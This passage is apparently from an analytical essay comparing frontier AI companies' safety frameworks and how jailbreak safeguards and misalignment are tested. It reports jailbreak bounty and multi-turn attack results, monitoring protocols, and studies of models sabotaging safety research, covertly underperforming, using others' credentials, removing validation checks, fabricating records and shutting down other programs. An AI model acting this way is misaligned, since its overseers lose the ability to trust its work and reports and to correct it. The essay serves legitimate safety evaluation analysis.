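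The company can accept the risk if it judges either that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The second judgement can only be as reliable as the company's tests for misalignment.

The new threshold is also weaker than it looks, because Google DeepMind requires a safety case only at its "Critical Capability Levels", which are reserved for severe harm. Its tracked levels cover harm that would be significant but not severe. The critical levels in the combined domain concern a model's contribution to AI research, so a very stealthy model that was mediocre at research would not need a safety case for misalignment under this rule.

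The 2026 version also drops the higher of the illustrative 2025 levels and has no similar level in its place. That level described a model that could undermine human control without detection even while people monitored its outputs, and Google DeepMind wrote at the time that it was still researching what to do about such a model. Google DeepMind has turned its illustration of the milder problem into a working rule.

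For misuse, Google DeepMind says the evidence might be tests showing that a model's refusal rate and robustness to jailbreaks together make it unlikely that attackers could get round the safeguards. For misalignment, it mentions tests of the safeguards, the model's propensities and the record of past incidents, but no rate comparable to the refusal rate.

Google DeepMind requires misalignment checks for high-risk internal use as well as for external release. It requires checks on misuse safeguards only before external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. However, the framework sets a definite time for only one assessment of a model's dangerous abilities, which is before the first external release. Other assessments take place "as appropriate", and a company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing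 it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, judges the update an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and a higher security standard. It finds the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders, a complaint that applies to both misuse and misalignment.

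### OpenAI's unfinished revision

Since August 2026, OpenAI has written more about misalignment than it did in its Preparedness Framework. It has not yet replaced the framework's second version, which dates from April 2025. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its current framework was no longer enough and that it needed a broader approach. In late September it added that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success) continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. The posts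 on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated specification of how its models should behave and an article on detecting misalignment, but no new Preparedness Framework.

The governance framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" and says the weapons tiers quantify a model's abilities. It says the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind stopped using the word "exploratory" for misalignment in April.

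At the lowest loss-of-control tier, a model deceives people only in narrow situations under heavy prompting. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including chain-of-thought monitoring, and can hide flaws in software from expert reviewers. At the top tier, it outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control.

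These tiers describe abilities, and OpenAI can test some of them by instructing a model to hide a flaw and asking experts to look for it. Such a test would not measure how likely the model is to hide flaws without being told to. Sandbagging is also a bigger worry when testing the ability to deceive than when testing most other abilities.

### Rules for monitoring during training

The August rules are more concrete than anything in OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the more capable Astra, which may have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking, it also requires monitoring whenever anyone runs the model with tools.

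Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model writes in. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and search the model's actions and reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

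An outsider with access could check whether OpenAI responds to what the monitors find within these time limits, and whether the monitors cover every run they should. Both checks would measure a safeguard against misalignment, but a company also needs to know how much the monitors miss in the runs they cover.

OpenAI also says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered such evidence from smaller runs. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

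On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That would make a safeguard against misalignment a condition for building more powerful systems. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks using perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. Perplexity could help define how powerful a model is, but developers would still need another way to show that their monitors work on it.

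### The promises side by side

| Company | Against misuse | Against misalignment | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, access controls, red-teaming and security | Regular reports on abilities, propensities, monitoring and risk, with further measures once AI can automate research | For misuse, protection no weaker than before. For misalignment, a published assessment that the company's leaders approve |
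| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Safeguards tested against attack, with a safety case at critical levels | Periodic risk assessments, with monitoring or other safeguards where the company finds them necessary | An internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misalignment, the company may instead judge harmful propensities very unlikely |
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Safeguards in proportion to the model's tier for cyberattacks and weapons | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of some models, exploratory tiers and, since August, monitoring of training with tools | The remaining risk falls within acceptable levels, allowing for safety margins |

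xAI's 2025 framework set numeric limits for both misalignment and misuse. For misalignment, xAI would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, the test of lying under pressure on which Grok 4 scored 43%. For misuse, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Meta's framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for misalignment.

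xAI's rule was easier to check than anything Anthropic or Google DeepMind promised about misalignment, and it was also the least reassuring. A model that lies on 49% of the questions would pass. A company can always find something to count, so critics who want a number for misalignment should also want a reason to think that the number tracks the danger.

### Misuse thresholds are vague too

The frameworks' misalignment limits are vague, and most of their misuse limits also depend on words such as "significantly", "substantial" and "meaningful". Google DeepMind's critical level for weapons is help that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI calls its cyber tiers measurable, but their published definitions contain no figures. A model reaches the middle tier if it substantially increases small organisations' abilities by removing the bottlenecks that keep them from attacking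 on a larger scale.

The companies also measure additional help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace scarce specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world where the best AI models were those of 2023. The same model could therefore provide "significant" help by one company's standard but not by another's.

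Companies do use test scores to help apply these definitions. OpenAI sets score levels in advance for tests that approximate each danger, and treats a high score as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. Experts then weigh the rest of the evidence, so the decision is still a judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments of every risk it covers will often involve some subjective analysis.

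Harmful manipulation is a form of misuse, but it also lacks mature thresholds. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both call their approach to it exploratory. OpenAI has written tiers for loss of control but none for manipulation, and it prefers to watch for manipulation campaigns after release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, calls the new framework clearly better than the first version, which had a single sentence on alignment, and welcomes its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it still finds the framework totally inadequate, above all on misalignment. It also criticises the sections on safeguards because they generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This weakens a promise to have safeguards against biological weapons, too.

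The critics' argument is therefore stronger when they compare what companies promise to do than when they compare how precisely companies define the dangers. Anthropic must keep its classifiers at a certain standard, but its main obligation for misaligned models in high-stakes settings is to report. OpenAI's monitoring rules are the best counterexample, but OpenAI adopted them after a serious incident and has not yet added them to its framework.

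### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California and the European Union have made them partly a legal matter. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In the EU, companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to assess the risk of loss of control alongside risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

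OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules. The framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The governance framework's definition of loss of control includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, or acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The framework applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

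These rules make it harder for a company to leave misalignment out of its framework, as Meta did in early 2025. They don't specify how much risk is acceptable or which test a model must pass. METR (2025) wrote a template framework that any company could copy, drawing mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53. METR does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, and warns that companies using it may not fully comply with the rules.

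The law could still matter more for misalignment than for misuse. Companies already had commercial and reputational reasons to stop their products from helping terrorists, and they had tests for that risk. A legal duty to assess loss of control forces them to write something down even where they have no good test. OpenAI's exploratory tiers may be an example, though OpenAI had already discussed some of the same abilities in 2025.

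### How outside experts score the companies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria covering how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. It adapts these criteria from risk management principles used in industries where failures can kill people.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among them on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost all the companies failed to set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate, to specify a level of AI ability at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for risks they had not yet thought of.

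The missing limits on tolerable risk are a reason to doubt that misuse is properly measured while misalignment is not. Without such a limit, a company can't use even an accurate block rate to decide whether to release a model. The failure to search for unknown risks is probably a bigger problem for misalignment, because companies have less idea what form the harm would take.

These scores apply to documents, not to what companies do, so a company with a poor framework can have good safeguards, or the reverse. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and Google DeepMind's new misalignment threshold. The rewrite may not raise Anthropic's score, because the company replaced some fixed requirements with arguments and reports.

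The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. They gave separate grades for Risk Assessment (how companies look for dangers) and Existential Safety (whether companies are prepared to keep control of much more powerful AI). In the Summer 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got higher than a D for Existential Safety.

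The existential safety grade comes closest to a grade for work on misalignment, but the 2026 index also lists Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard against misuse, among companies' efforts in this area. There is a case for including them, since an engineered pandemic could threaten humanity's survival even if no model is misaligned. But a company could then get some credit for existential safety from a good misuse filter, so a reader who took the grade as a verdict on misalignment would be misled.

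## Tests of safeguards against misuse

Anthropic can promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones because it can measure their robustness. Testers list requests that no member of the public should get help with, send each one to the protected model, with or without a jailbreak, and record whether it answers. They can repeat an attack a thousand times, or save it and try it on later classifiers. They can also tell whether an attack succeeded, because the company can compare the answer with one from a version of the model without safeguards.

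### What testers count

The simplest measures of a safeguard are the refusal rate and the share of attacks that the model or its filters block. Neither means much without a matching figure for harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) demonstrates this with disguised prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. A model could refuse 99% of disguised harmful requests because it recognizes the harm despite the disguise, or because it refuses every disguised request. Only testing it on harmless requests in the same disguise can show which.

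The software that scores the answers can also be wrong. In the same paper, an automated judge reported successful jailbreaks for 61 to 70% of harmless, undisguised requests. That error made the models look less safe than they were. According to the paper, though, a broken test more often reports that no attack succeeded, and people are less likely to look for a bug when the result is good.

To measure how safeguards affect ordinary users, testers count the harmless requests that go unanswered. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a model without added protection refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. With an added instruction that primed it to refuse, the model refused 39%. With the same instruction, it refused 86% of 400 different prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. The refusal rate thus depends on the test set, and a company can reduce this dependence by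 measuring refusals in its real traffic.

Testers also measure the attacker's effort by recording how many hours a skilled person needs to find a jailbreak, and companies offer bounties to anyone who reports one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a bounty range of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. At the top of that range, someone who needed 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour. If few people claim the bounties, the filter may be strong, or someone else may pay more for jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore planned to watch black markets for higher prices.

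### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported the first large test of Anthropic's filters. The filters are trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer.

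The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine of them answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no participant answered more than six, even when all of that participant's reports were combined.

But the filter in this test also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical filter against chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, and raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. They tested this version only with automated attacks. The paper's abstract reports both the thousands of hours of human testing and the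 0.38-point increase, but these results come from different filters.

The test also revealed problems outside the classifiers that made them look weaker than they were. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the best entries exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that their evaluation had been easier to beat than the safeguards.

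Sharma and colleagues also tried to connect these results to a real weapon. Their simple model, which they call illustrative, treats making one as a series of steps and gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak is dangerous because success on one question carries over to the next.

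### The protections of May 2025

Before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it also ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, four got past it on all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each, with an average of 50. It warned that the classifiers it would use in its products were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust.

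Anthropic tested the new classifiers separately before release. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts based on 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of attacks that had worked in bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

They blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of VCT, a test of practical virology. Both tests leave out the most dangerous questions, so a block rate can be too high as well as too low, and Anthropic didn't want 100%.

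The company also measured how quickly it could respond to new attacks. It trained a classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of a set of red-teaming data and tested it on the second half, where the success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days. The share of questions wrongly blocked in a graduate-level biology test also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

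Anthropic gave no number for the risk itself, which it said "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. It did estimate that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days.

That is compatible with a 99.7% block rate because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Anthropic's argument also assumes that a novice would need help over weeks or months and would lose access when the company fixed the problem. Anthropic was less confident about someone who could quickly get a useful plan and then carry it out without the model.

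### The 2026 successors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since rebuilt the system. The new version evaluates questions and answers together instead of separately. A probe, which is a detector that needs little compute, first checks the model's internal activity for signs of harm during every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

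People tried to jailbreak each stage of the redesign. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" in these tests if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
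| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system looks nearly four times as robust as the earlier classifiers, but that comparison depends on a single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, a system no more robust than the earlier one would still show one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final system adds only 3.5% as much as the earlier one did.

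Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the programme had found one for the third system in the table either, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore weak evidence of what the most skilled attackers could do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also attacked versions of the system, as did its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI. Cunningham and colleagues thank them for this work, but the figures in the comparison come from tests by Anthropic, which built the filter, chose the questions and graded the answers.

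Google DeepMind has built a similar system against cyberattacks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of recent research, reports that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method Google DeepMind tried. The review describes cyberattacks as a harder area than the weapons Anthropic's filters cover, so the two results don't show which company has the better filter.

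### Single prompts and whole conversations

Many published refusal rates come from tests that send one prompt and score one answer. In 2026 the technology company Cisco compared this method with attacks that continued over several messages, using 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It sent 30,090 single prompts and held 1,456 conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for the attacks:

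| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but worse in conversations. Settings also matter. With reasoning switched on, the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reports such differences, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

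Cisco sells security products, and its recommendation that customers add protection outside the model suits its business. Its tests also covered hate speech and specialised advice, so they don't directly measure the filters companies use against biological weapons. But they show that a model's refusal rate on single prompts can be a poor guide to how it will handle a persistent user.

Anthropic made a similar argument in a paper on safety evaluations published on 13 November 2026, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail a person in crisis who needs support or directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details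 that could enable harm. A test should therefore count both harmful help and needless refusals as failures.

Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard reports that one model plays the user and reacts to the answers of the model being tested, and that the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This rule is strict because even a model that handled each message correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get through a ten-message conversation without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

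The paper also warns that AI judges can miss harmful details, favour long answers or models from their own company, or pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic wants developers to check these judges against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. Its own classifier tests followed some of the paper's advice before it appeared, measuring refusals in real traffic and letting attackers continue over many messages. However, the scoring that Sharma and colleagues used gave too much credit for length.

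### What the block rate leaves out

A block rate covers only the attacks in the test. Sharma and colleagues reported thousands of hours of attempts that produced no universal jailbreak, but later testers found four in a system with the same basic design, after an average of 27 hours of work. The later system was tuned to refuse far fewer harmless requests, which may explain part of the difference, but attackers had also learned. Anthropic expects them to keep inventing methods that its current filters don't stop.

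A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A count of successful attacks doesn't capture this difference. The variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that reduces the model's ability less.

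Requests that each look harmless can also add up to harm. In its 2025 report, Anthropic judged this unlikely because it designs its classifiers to block such attempts. That is encouraging, but the report gives no separate success rate for these attempts. Even a filter that reads a whole conversation can't connect requests that someone spreads across several conversations or other companies' models.

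The block rate also does not apply to a model whose weights are public or stolen. Stein-Perlman complains that companies avoid discussing what happens if a sophisticated thief steals the weights and they then spread to extremists. Anthropic's report does briefly consider a thief who makes a model widely available without safeguards, but calls this unlikely, partly because Anthropic expects to notice and act to shut the copy down.

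Finally, the filter has to be running. Stein-Perlman thought in 2025 that some companies' protections seemed adequate when on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. Anthropic exempts some users after vetting them. It thinks an outage in which its output classifiers fail but the model keeps answering would be worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available, but it expects such outages to be rare. The Next Web has since reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, so a 99.7% block rate would not apply to those chats.

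### From a blocked answer to a prevented harm

A blocked answer prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone cause it. Anthropic tested part of this in 2025 with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight used a model without safeguards, and eight used a model with safeguards through a tool that had an expert's jailbreak built in.

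The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. In this trial, the safeguards removed most of the model's benefit even though the jailbreak had technically defeated them. But Anthropic tested only one jailbreak on eight people, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model's answers as much.

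Planning how to make a virus is also much easier than making one, so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 participants to work with AI models or with only the internet, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. The participants attempted laboratory procedures that have both harmless and dangerous uses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

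These percentages represent about four and five people, respectively. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but with so few finishers it could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help.

The result still matters for interpreting the written tests, on which the best models were already outperforming experts. Hong and colleagues note that these tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice knows what to ask and how to use the answer. Epoch AI had raised the same concern about physical obstacles in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, but it thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because the written tests made the danger plausible, though they didn't prove it.

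The harm a filter prevents can change while its block rate stays the same. Blocking 99.7% of novices' attempts prevents little harm if the model wouldn't have helped them in the laboratory anyway. If its successor does help, the same block rate prevents much more harm, and the 0.3% of attempts that get through also become more dangerous.

### How much easier misuse is to measure

This is a strong reply to the critics' claim that misuse can be measured and misalignment can't. In the invented example earlier, better filters lowered the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. No company could estimate those figures from the block rates in the tests described here. It would also need to know how many people will try to build a weapon, how long they will persist, how much the model would help them in practice, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

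Some difficulties in testing misuse safeguards resemble those in testing for misalignment. An attacker with a private jailbreak has good reason to hide it, so a company may see good results while its filter is failing. Tests of either risk may also be weak evidence of behaviour in other settings. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research described this general problem to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

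Misuse tests still have an advantage over misalignment tests. Testers know which requests are harmful before they start, and they can pay outsiders to try to break the filter. A successful jailbreak is clear evidence of a fault, and the company can repeat it after a repair to see whether the repair worked. Researchers can also give people a model and measure what they can do with it. In a misalignment test, by contrast, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

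The critics are therefore right about safeguards, which companies can compare and improve using measurements. Their argument is weaker if they mean the risk of a catastrophe, because the estimate for misuse also depends on judgement.

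## Tests for misalignment

OpenAI has forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use and then compared the forecast with what happened, which suggests that misalignment can be measured. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the method. Researchers take past conversations with users, remove identifying details and have the new model continue them. The rate at which it misbehaves is their forecast. In 8 of 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer to the true rate than one based on earlier production data. It was also more accurate than an estimate from deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases compared.

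Those are small numbers, but a company could hardly run the same check on a filter against weapons, since successful attackers hide their jailbreaks.

The forecast works only for misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in a sample of conversations and plain enough for a grader to recognise. The kinds of misalignment that worry people most may be too rare and too hard to recognise.

### OpenAI's three methods

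In a post of 3 December 2026, OpenAI describes three ways it measures alignment: fixed tests, observation of real work, and AI auditors that search for failures. OpenAI considers the three together stronger evidence than any one alone.

A fixed test often starts from a fault the company has already found. OpenAI builds a set of tasks around the fault and tests every new model on them to see whether the problem is getting better or worse. Its tests of the GPT-6.2 models check, among other things, whether an agent works around an explicit denial of permission, hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a job, takes destructive actions, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI acknowledges that even tests with good coverage may not predict what a model does in deployment, because the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour.

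Observing models during training and use covers a much wider range of situations than designed tests do. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI counts the moments its monitors flag as possible misalignment and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also monitors its own staff's use of its models, where it has seen unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. But the results depend on what people ask the models to do and on what the monitors can detect, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. OpenAI also points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, it is harder to learn what the model would have done without the safeguard.

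The conversations used for forecasting are a compromise between testing and observation. They work less well for agents, because agents need tools that respond to them. OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the original code and a record of what the tools originally returned. If a simulated response contradicts something the agent has already seen, the agent may realize that its environment is simulated.

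The AI auditors use a lot of computing power to look for misaligned behavior, changing the task or its setting and adapting each attempt to what the model does. They have caught models using other people's credentials to complete a task, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that how much the auditors find depends on their access and resources, and doesn't show how often the same failures happen in real work. For example, a failure on an auditor's ten-thousandth attempt proves that the failure is possible but gives very little evidence of its frequency. OpenAI therefore turns some of these discoveries into fixed tests, which measure how often a model fails under set conditions.

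The auditors do roughly what human jailbreakers do in misuse testing, but they have to find strange behaviour and judge whether it counts as misalignment.

### Predicting loss of control from 29 tasks

OpenAI's methods produce many separate results but include no rule for combining them into one estimate of risk. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They use "loss of control" to mean an AI system operating outside effective human control in a way that would be very hard or impossible to reverse.

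They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct takes a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision. In their version the three factors are misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E). They divide these into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking ability and deception, and measure the aspects with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks. The overall score is the product

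M × C × E

Multiplying the scores matters because each factor is supposed to be necessary. For example, a model with hypothetical scores of 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would have a product of 0.12. If training removed the bad motive entirely, the product would drop to zero. An average would still be 0.37, which would make a capable but harmless model look fairly dangerous.

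Huang and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts anything. They wrote 20 risk scenarios with 20 variations each, for 400 cases, and ran 13 models through them in contained simulations. In one scenario, where the agent was short of memory on a shared computer, Gemini 3 Pro shut down other programs. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a second AI model, acting as monitor, didn't detect it.

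The scores correlated with the models' average failure rates at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers used the scores to predict failures for each combination of model and scenario. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 70% of the variation between models, but only about a third of the variation between combinations of model and scenario. The score is therefore much better at identifying a risky model than at predicting where that model will fail.

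Thirteen models is also a small sample. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 would be roughly 0.54 to 0.95, but they aren't really independent, since five of them come from Alibaba's Qwen family.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed considerably more often, so the score reflects more than ability. Huang and colleagues also used the results to improve a model. They retrained one Qwen model only on the motives where it had scored badly, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25% with almost no loss of general ability. Retraining it on every motive reduced failures by the same amount but made it noticeably worse at other work. Adding a monitor that had information about the model's particular weaknesses brought the rate down to 22%. A developer who can find a weakness, reduce it and measure the improvement is in much the same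 position as one who patches a filter after a jailbreak.

All 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but nobody knows what score would go with a real loss of control, so 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score on simulations, since a real loss of control would be fully observable only after containment had failed, and they call for more realistic simulations. Some of their scenarios also push the model quite hard. The instructions for the agent that was short of memory described shutdowns as a common way to compete for resources. A model that goes along with this has failed, but perhaps by being too obedient rather than by pursuing a goal of its own.

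### Would a model sabotage safety research?

A narrower test can examine one risk more closely, such as the risk that a model secretly does safety research badly. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how the institute, in collaboration with Anthropic, tested four Claude models for this. Two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, had not yet been released.

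The institute wrote 297 scenarios in which the model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has to finish a whole task without human help. The scenarios differ in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it would threaten the model's continued operation. An AI grader read the transcripts and people reviewed them. The grader flagged some cases as sabotage, but the reviewers judged all of these flags to be mistakes. They found no model that started sabotaging research unprompted.

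In a second test, the institute gave the model a history of reasoning and actions, written by another model, in which sabotage had already begun. The tested model had to continue from there, and could either expose and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
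| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

These rates are real and differ between models, but it is less clear how they relate to risk. In a laboratory that uses several models, one might inherit a corrupted task from another, but UK AISI calls the evidence from this test less direct than that from the unprompted test. It doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

OpenAI later found something closer to the original worry in its own GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed the model adding unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then built a test from matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist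 when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

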